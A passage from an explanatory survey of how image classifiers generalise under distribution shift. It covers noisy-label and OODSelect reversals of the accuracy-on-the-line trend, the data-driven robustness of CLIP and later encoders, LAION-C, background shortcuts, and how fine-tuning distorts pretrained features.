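The similarity term measures whether two classifiers respond to the same changes in the features, so penalising it pushes them to rely on different features. In the resulting plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones, then fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose further. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training, the plot showed a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported, instead of the falling trend. Much of the trend had come from differences in length of training, which this selection removed. Pooling also made trends within individual networks hard to see, because the networks differed in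 overall accuracy at the new hospital.

The falling trend also appeared without the penalty, which few people would use in training. Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets using only standard training methods and found the trend to some extent in four. One of the four was Waterbirds, whose makers pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds so that the background would be a shortcut. These results show that a falling trend can occur, but they give little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. Where it occurs, choosing the model with the best score on familiar pictures will miss the best one for new pictures.

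### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a better score can go with worse results on new pictures. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, cannot learn the wrong labels from the features that matter, so it memorises those pictures using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. This may do little harm on familiar pictures, but if the nuisance features change in new pictures, the network's answers change with them.

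Their theorem covers a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features. Each has a weight between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes the score towards the wrong answer by an average of γ per unit of weight. Let C be the largest score the classifier gives to any picture on the positive side, which must be no more than kτγ, and let σ describe how much the shift varies. Then the chance that the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

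1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 1 and σ = 2, the bound is 43% for 50 nuisance features and 86% for 100. In both cases, the classifier may be perfect on familiar pictures. In a separate example, Sanyal and colleagues show that a classifier relies more on nuisance features the more label noise it has fitted.

The theorem only gives a minimum error rate on shifted data, so the evidence that the line slopes downwards comes from experiments. In one, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks to classify satellite images, using a training set in which the region was a clue to the label. They corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all of these labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test. The trend was positive with clean labels,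 and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit every noisy label.

More data does not necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more of them to memorise. In the group's simulations, larger noisy training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. But the simulated noise level of 0.5 is extreme. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 ImageNet test labels, so this mechanism is unlikely to matter much for networks trained on ImageNet alone.

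### Searching for the pictures that reverse the trend

A trend can be positive over a whole test set but negative in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such parts without needing information about what the pictures show.

They begin by training a large number of models on the same data and recording which shifted pictures each one gets right. Let Zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i is right about picture j and 0 otherwise, and let sⱼ be 1 if the method selects picture j. The accuracy of model i on the selection is

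bᵢ(s) = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

The aim is to pick S pictures so that the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy a and selected accuracy b(s), both on the probit scale, is as low as possible. There are far too many possible selections to try them all, so the method lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values step by step to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

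The second term keeps the size of the selection close to S. The method changes only which pictures are selected, not the set of models or their in-distribution scores.

A search this flexible could find pictures that happen to reverse the trend for one set of models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models into three groups, using one to choose the pictures, one to tune the method and one to measure the correlations they reported.

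Their largest result is for chest X-rays. The 1,800 models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any of a set of conditions, then tested on a fifth, MIMIC, with 71,433 X-rays. Across the models, accuracy on the four training collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all of MIMIC, but −0.60 with accuracy on a selection of 55,000 of its X-rays.

The table gives the largest selection with a clearly negative correlation, around −0.3 or lower, in each image dataset.

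| Shifted test set | Models trained | Pictures | Largest reversed selection | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| Photographs from a different collection (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Camera traps | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
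| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

None of these involves testing ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet classes, and the trends were looser to begin with. Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as "accuracy on the line". The X-rays' correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of 0.74, which Baek and colleagues would have classed as weak. The results therefore do not contradict the very tight linear trend for ImageNetV2, but they show that a loose positive trend guarantees little.

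### Does a reversed selection prove a shortcut?

Salaudeen and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that models rely on spurious correlations. In their checks, random selections of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set doesn't cause the reversal. Selections of the pictures that most models got wrong had correlations near zero, so general difficulty doesn't cause it either. The reversal weakened but remained when they chose pictures using models from one family of networks and measured the correlation on models from another. Choosing the pictures least like the training pictures, as judged by CLIP's features, did not reproduce the reversal.

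These checks make a fluke unlikely, but they do not show that better models do worse on most of the 55,000 X-rays, because the method can also reverse the trend by leaving out the pictures that favour better models most. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays. On 230 of them, a weak model gets 50% right and a strong one 80%. On 670, both get 70%. On the other 100, the weak model gets 60% and the strong one 40%. Over the whole set, the strong model scores 69.3% and the weak one 64.4%. Without the 230, the strong model scores 66.1% and the weak one 68.7%. The trend is reversed on the remaining 77% of the set, although the strong model does worse on only 100 of the 1,000 X-rays. A correlation also does not measure how large the differences in accuracy are.

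Shortcuts or wrong labels could explain the pictures on which stronger models really do worse. A shortcut is plausible because Zech and colleagues found that a network can tell hospitals apart almost perfectly. Wrong labels could also be responsible because, in a task with two answers, a model gets credit on a mislabelled X-ray only when it is mistaken, so better models score lower on those X-rays. Software extracted MIMIC's labels from radiologists' reports, and some of them are presumably wrong. The check with the most misclassified pictures does not rule this out, since those pictures would not include a mislabelled X-ray on which the models disagree.

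Another result is evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which match pictures to text, without training them on any of the X-ray collections. On the selected X-rays, their correlation was 0.94. Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores here too, so the reversal probably depends on what the other models learned from their training hospitals. The researchers caution that this does not prove vision-language models are robust, because both sets of X-rays may be equally unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their original training data.

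The selections give only a rough idea of what the shortcut might be. In the camera-trap pictures, the method tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots and to leave out bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, which suggests a cue. Among the X-rays, a label for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selection and 61% of the full set. The selection also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. The share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same, at 39% against 38%, so the reversal doesn't come from selecting more healthy or more sick patients. The group also asked language models to describe the selections, but the descriptions were unreliable, and one of them mentioned extreme weather in the selected sketches.

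Running the same search on in-distribution test images would help show whether the reversal is related to the change of hospital. Showing that a particular cue is responsible would require changing only that cue, as *Noise or Signal* did with backgrounds, and then checking whether the models that score best on familiar images have the largest drop in score.

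## What web-scale pretraining changed, 2021 to 2026

Up to 2020, no training method had made an ImageNet network much more accurate on new photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, was the first model to exceed that prediction by a wide margin. It learned from 400 million captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. By 2025, models of the same type scored above 90% on ImageNet-A, where standard ResNet-50s score close to zero.

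According to the best evidence, most of this gain comes from the training pictures and very little from the captions. Web collections include sketches, blurred snapshots and photos of chairs lying on their sides, so a model trained on one may do well on these tests partly because it has already seen similar images.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. All embeddings have the same length, so a picture can be compared with a sentence. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its caption's embedding.

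For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues searched the web for pictures whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pictures per search term. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, which was slow because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Training the network only to match the captions in a batch to their pictures was about 12 times as efficient.

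Each batch has 32,768 pairs. Scale every embedding to length one, and write uᵢ for picture i and vⱼ for caption j. Their similarity is uᵢ · vⱼ, the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty for picture i is

−ln [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is the temperature, a number that training also adjusts. The penalty is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching penalty compares each caption with all the pictures, and training lowers the average of the two penalties.

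Zero-shot classification uses class names in place of captions. Suppose the botanical garden wants to separate daisies, roses and tulips. It gives the text network the sentence "A photo of a daisy." and similar ones for the other two flowers. If a new photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 to the three sentences, dividing by a τ of 0.01 gives scores of 30, 26 and 22, and the softmax gives "daisy" a probability of 98%. The sentence embeddings serve as the final layer's weights, so the garden gets a classifier without labelling any photographs.

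The wording used to describe each class affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the construction machine called a crane, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Using a sentence containing the class name instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5 points.

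The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The term "zero-shot" slightly overstates how new the classes were to CLIP. The search terms used to collect its training images included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the images probably covered those classes.

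Zero-shot CLIP beat a linear probe on ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets, but lost by more than 10 points on Oxford 102 Flowers. On that dataset, a linear probe trained on CLIP's features with one photograph of each flower also did better than zero-shot CLIP, which used only the flowers' names. The garden has 20 labelled photographs of each kind, so training a probe on them would be a better choice than relying on names. CLIP was also weak at counting objects and at finding tumours in lymph-node tissue, though Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test of tumour detection means much, since almost no untrained person could do it either.

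### A smaller drop on new photographs

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet networks with the same accuracy. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) reported that accuracy dropped by 12 points on ImageNetV2 for most ImageNet networks and by 6 points for CLIP models.

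CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet and about 6 points lower, or about 70%, on ImageNetV2. The line fitted by Baek and colleagues predicts about 64% on ImageNetV2 for a network with CLIP's ImageNet score, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points. The effective robustness of EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, was 1.1 points.

The difference on ImageNet-A is far larger. The CLIP model that Taesiri and colleagues tested scored about 70 points higher than a ResNet-50 with similar ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-50 did so badly because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. But this doesn't explain why CLIP also scored far higher than networks that weren't used for the filtering, such as DeiT.

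### Why the captions are not the cause

CLIP differed from earlier networks in the number and choice of its training pictures, its use of captions and written prompts, and its training objective. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

They ruled out the number of pictures because, in earlier experiments, networks trained on a fraction of a collection lost accuracy but stayed on the same line. Those experiments used only subsets of small collections, so they are indirect evidence about a collection of 400 million pictures.

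To test the effect of captions, the group needed pictures with both a caption and a class label. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they looked up the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags, and recovered text for 463,622 training photographs. The text contained the class name in 94% of cases. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and their text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same photographs and their class labels.

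The network trained on captions and the one trained on labels had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Training on captions also gave lower ImageNet accuracy, 31.5% against 48.7% with labels. Replacing each caption with a sentence that only named the class raised accuracy to 50.5% but left effective robustness unchanged. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network, which had already learned from all 400 million captions, also improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

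The opposite experiment kept the pictures from a web collection but removed most of the language. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million captioned pictures from Flickr, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on these pictures with SimCLR, which uses no text and trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to use as labels, so a photograph described as the ruins of a church was labelled "church". They fine-tuned the network on the 1.7 million pictures this labelled, 11% of the set.

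The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on all of the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the first had no language model.

Prompts and the training objective made little difference to effective robustness either. The group tried over a hundred combinations of class names and sentences, some with random words around the name. A few raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate on ImageNet, and only as much as mixing in random guesses does. Networks trained on ImageNet images with SimCLR-like objectives had little or no effective robustness.

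This is strong evidence that captions don't explain CLIP's robustness, because the networks being compared had trained on the same pictures. The evidence for Fang and colleagues' explanation, a more diverse training distribution, is less complete. They didn't measure diversity, and their own models were far less accurate than CLIP. ImageNet and YFCC-15M both rely heavily on Flickr, so the website can't explain the difference in robustness. One plausible cause is that ImageNet's workers kept only pictures that clearly showed the class, while nobody checked YFCC-15M in this way, but no experiment in the study tested the effect of that selection separately.

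Captions remain useful for a more practical reason. They let people assemble hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

### Scores in 2025 without labelled examples

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of CLIP-style models trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million videos. The table compares their zero-shot scores, in per cent, with those of SigLIP and SigLIP 2, similar models from Google, and one of the smaller CLIP models of 2021. The CLIP scores come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

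| Model | Weights in the image network (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 0.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | – | 47.9 | 74.0 |
| SigLIP, base size | 0.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 90.2 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 0.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 91.7 |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 0.1 | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 |
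| Perception Encoder, large | 0.3 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 95.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 |

The largest Perception Encoder scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. This is less surprising given that ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, most of them easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000, including closely related ones. A zero-shot model can also attempt the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks, and the largest Perception Encoder scored 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

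Small models score much lower than the best image models, which now exceed 90% on ImageNet-A. A base-size model, such as one run on a phone, can be expected to score between 45% and 62%. Size may not be the only reason. The three newer base models used images 224 pixels wide, while the largest Perception Encoder used images 448 pixels wide, and the higher resolution must help on a test full of small animals in large scenes.

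Some of the improvement came from training choices. Bolya and colleagues kept the same 2.3 billion pictures and the same amount of computing, and found that finishing training on larger pictures added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on an average that also included the shifted tests. More cropping, flipping and changes of brightness added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. These gains don't necessarily count as effective robustness, because Taori and colleagues had found that in accurate networks a small gain on ImageNet goes with a much larger one on ImageNet-A anyway.

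Adjusting a small model while it is in use doesn't close the gap either. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled test pictures, such as by making its predictions agree across several crops of a picture. The best raised the base-size CLIP's accuracy from 47.9% to 58.4% on ImageNet-A and from 25.5% to 30.9% on corrupted photographs. Two methods scored below 5% on the corrupted photographs.

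### Scores with a linear probe

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion weights without captions. It has no text network to match images to class names, so they evaluated it with a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They evaluated the other encoders the same way.

| Model, with a linear probe | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
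|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 81.1 |

These probe results are not comparable with the zero-shot ones. On ObjectNet, DINOv3 trails Perception Encoder by 1.2 points when both are probed, but by 9.2 points when its probe score (79.0%) is compared with Perception Encoder's zero-shot score (88.2%). The corresponding gaps on ImageNet-A are 2.1 and 5.7 points. Perception Encoder scored 3.9 points higher on ImageNet with the probe than zero-shot, but 8.0 points lower on ObjectNet, which resembles the loss of robustness that fine-tuning can cause.

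DINOv3, which is trained without captions, nearly matches the best caption-trained models on every test here. This supports the view that captions are not essential, but the evidence is weaker because DINOv3's training data includes some of ImageNet's own photographs.

Small models do worse under this protocol as well. Four base-size encoders scored between 57% and 67% on ObjectNet, while the smallest DINOv3, with 21 million weights, scored 50.9%. That model has slightly fewer weights than a ResNet-50, and the much larger ResNet-152 scored 29% in 2019, so larger networks don't explain all of the progress. However, the small DINOv3 was trained to imitate a 7-billion-weight model and used larger images.

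### Removing the pictures that resemble the test

A training set of hundreds of millions of pictures is bound to include some that look very much like test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the training pictures that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own photographs do, then trained CLIP models on the rest. The models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of equal accuracy.

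CLIP's scores therefore do not come mainly from near-copies of the test pictures in its training data, but they could still come from a broader familiarity with similar pictures. Removing the drawings that most resemble a test sketch of a cat can leave many other drawings of cats, while an ImageNet network has trained on almost none. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and a 2024 follow-up for the finding that test sets defined by a style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. This overlap makes a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch weaker evidence of how a model would handle a style absent from its training data.

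The same is true of ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the benchmark's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures.

Training on damaged pictures is evidently not enough to make a model classify them reliably. The 400 million images used to train the base-size CLIP presumably included many, yet its accuracy still fell from 66.7% on ordinary photographs to 25.5% on corrupted ones.

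### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test web-trained models on damage they are unlikely to have met. It has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- a mosaic that replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour
- glitches that shift strips of the picture sideways and separate the colour channels
- short vertical lines that keep the colours but break up the outlines
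- a checkerboard of very light and very dark squares
- overlapping geometric shapes
- small stickers cut from other photographs

LAION-C contains more than 130,000 distorted versions of ImageNet validation photographs, in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION's images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

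The group tested 58 models and 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark room, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

| | All six | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, best model overall | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
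| CLIP, large vision transformer | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 |
| Base-size vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 47.1 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| CLIP, base-size vision transformer | 36.4 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
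| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |

The models vary far more than they do on ImageNet-C, and the best models beat the best human participants. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people were well ahead in the cue-conflict and corruption experiments of 2018.

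In the human comparison, each person saw only two of the six distortions, so "best person" combines the top scorers among about six people per distortion. The models' lead comes entirely from three of the distortions. On the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, EVA-G averages 77% and the best people 47%. The best people lead on the other three (the mosaic, lines and glitches), averaging 64% to EVA-G's 58%.

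The lead on shapes and stickers may not reflect better recognition of objects. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models work out the answer from the bits of background still visible. EVA models are also trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which could help them with the stickers. Models and people still make rather different mistakes. Their overlap is at most about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

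GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two chat models from 2024, had to choose from a written list of the 16 categories. Both scored above the average person but below the best one. Their successors may well do better.

Web-scale pretraining does not guarantee a good score on LAION-C. A base-size transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K's 14 million labelled pictures scored 47.1%, while a base-size CLIP pretrained on about two billion web pictures scored 36.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the CLIP model divides pictures into coarser patches, which could matter when the picture is already in pieces. Almost all of the web-trained image classifiers had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs before the test, so their scores reflect both kinds of training.

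### Backgrounds still mislead CLIP

Training on more images does not remove a shortcut if the added images have the same pattern. Most polar bears in web photos presumably stand on snow, so a model trained on a very large collection of them can still rely on snow to recognise the bears.

The clearest evidence that the background affects the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP comes from Waterbirds, the artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land and water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The same birds appear on both backgrounds, so the background must be responsible for the differences.

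CounterAnimal tests for the same effect in unedited photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of pictures of 45 ImageNet animals from the wildlife site iNaturalist, sorted into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as grass for a polar bear. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original CounterAnimal study was more than 5 points less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds.

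Researchers dispute how much of that gap comes from the background. A photograph of a polar bear on grass may also show the bear from further away or at a different angle. When the 2025 study used a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, the gap stayed at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. Its replacement test varies these factors for each object separately.

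CLIP may still rely on misleading cues less than ImageNet networks do. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well models separate images of a class from images that only share a misleading cue with it, and CLIP did better than linear classifiers. It did much worse when a class name had two meanings or when the picture contained writing. Neither problem affects an ordinary ImageNet classifier much, since it isn't trained on text. Larger CLIP models did better in all of these cases.

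### What familiarity explains

Familiarity with similar images explains well how web-trained models perform on tests defined by a style. The web is full of drawings, so a web-trained model that recognises a drawn cat has not had to generalise from photographs. Familiarity also fits the experiments on captions, where changing the training images moved a model off the usual line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on unfamiliar images, while changing almost anything else did not. It may also explain why CLIP did badly on lymph-node tissue, which few people photograph and caption.

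Exposure to similar images during pretraining explains the LAION-C results less well. Hardly anyone posts pictures of dogs divided into light and dark squares, yet the large CLIP transformer classified 98.6% of the checkerboard images correctly. It seems most likely that the model has some real ability to cope with new kinds of damage, even if part of its lead on the sticker images comes from the background. That ability varies widely between models, and a base-size CLIP has much less of it.

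A large web-trained model should handle a garden flower photographed at dusk or through greenhouse glass, because people often post such pictures online. Microscope slides of diseased leaves are less common there, so 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A is little reason to expect good results on them.

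## What fine-tuning does to a robust model

Most of CLIP's robustness comes from its varied training pictures, and fine-tuning it on a narrower collection can remove part of that robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The largest drop was on ImageNet-A, from 77.7% to 65.4%.

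Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 70.5% to 76.8% but reduced the model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts 64.7% for the original model and 76.5% for the fine-tuned one, so effective robustness fell from 5.8 points to 0.3. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for pictures like those in ImageNetV2, but the original model would have been better for pictures like those in ImageNet-A.

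### Robustness rises, then fades

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training images. They took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then fell. By the end, none remained on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had little effective robustness at any stage.

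At its peak, the best network correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model got wrong, or about 10% of them. The 237 pictures came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern in them. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak is a poor remedy, because accuracy on both familiar and shifted pictures was still rising.

Forgetting the pretraining task does not seem to explain the loss of robustness, because preventing most of it did not help. When the group fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness than it did without them. Changing the order of easy and hard training pictures did not solve the problem either.

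### Fine-tuning against a linear probe

A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so comparing it with fine-tuning shows the effect of changing them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on ten shifted test sets in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, starting from CLIP and from networks pretrained without labels. On new images similar to the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probe 82.9%. On the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%.

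The table shows percentage accuracy on the shifted images. The last column is for a combined method described below, and its ImageNet figure is derived from the published average.

| Training pictures and shifted test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; similar classes from another collection (STL) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10; a close replication (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
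| 30 broad classes; new subclasses (Entity-30) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| 17 kinds of animal; new subclasses (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Sketches; photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America; Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet; average of four shifted sets | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

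In Living-17, for example, the network trains on black bears and sloth bears and must recognise brown bears and polar bears as bears. The probe was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten tests. Fine-tuning did better only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the original test sets.

The probe's average lead of 7 points is a poor guide to what a user should expect, because most of it comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where the probe led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven tests, its lead averages only about 1 point, partly because it trailed by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1.

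### Why the features stop fitting

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. A small version has two inputs, one feature and one output:

feature = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

output = v × feature

Suppose the right answer is 15x₁ + 15x₂, and pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 4. The feature is perfect, because a final weight v of 3.75 gives the right answer for every input. The user's training pictures all have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while the shifted pictures have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the right answer is 15 for both.

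A linear probe leaves b₁ and b₂ at 4 and finds v = 3.75, so it gets the shifted pictures right as well. Fine-tuning starts with a new final weight, v = 0, and adjusts all three numbers. Write e for the remaining error, 15 − v × b₁. Each small training step changes the weights in proportion to these amounts:

- v changes by e × b₁
- b₁ changes by e × v × x₁, which is e × v
- b₂ changes by e × v × x₂, which is zero

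The weight b₂ never changes, because x₂ is zero in every training picture. The other two weights, v and b₁, both grow, and their squares rise by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 16. Training ends when v × b₁ reaches 15, at v = 3 and b₁ = 5.

The fine-tuned network gives the correct output for the training pictures, 3 × 5 = 15, but gives 3 × 4 = 12 for the shifted ones, because the final layer has adjusted to a feature that grew in one direction and not in the other. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early would not help here, because v climbs from 0 to 3 and never reaches 3.75, the value that would give 15 in the unchanged direction. For larger linear networks with perfect pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues prove under mild conditions that fine-tuning from a random or zero final layer leaves some error on shifted data throughout training,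 while a linear probe leaves none.

The argument depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had set b₂ to 5, fine-tuning would by luck give the right answer of 15 for the shifted pictures, while the probe would give 18.75. Real networks show a similar dependence. With weaker pretrained features on Living-17, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted pictures and the probe scored 66%.

Other checks on real networks mostly support the theory. Fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, below the probe's 67.1%, even when the group used shifted test pictures to decide when to stop training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures further than those of shifted pictures, as predicted, but the difference was small (an average distance of 0.0188 compared with 0.0167). In the two-input example the shifted feature doesn't move at all, so it exaggerates how separate the two kinds of picture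 are in a deep network.

### Training the final layer first

If the trouble starts with a poor final layer, a user can train that layer first. The method has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train a linear probe on the new labelled pictures.
2. Unfreeze everything and fine-tune, starting from the probe's final layer instead of random weights.

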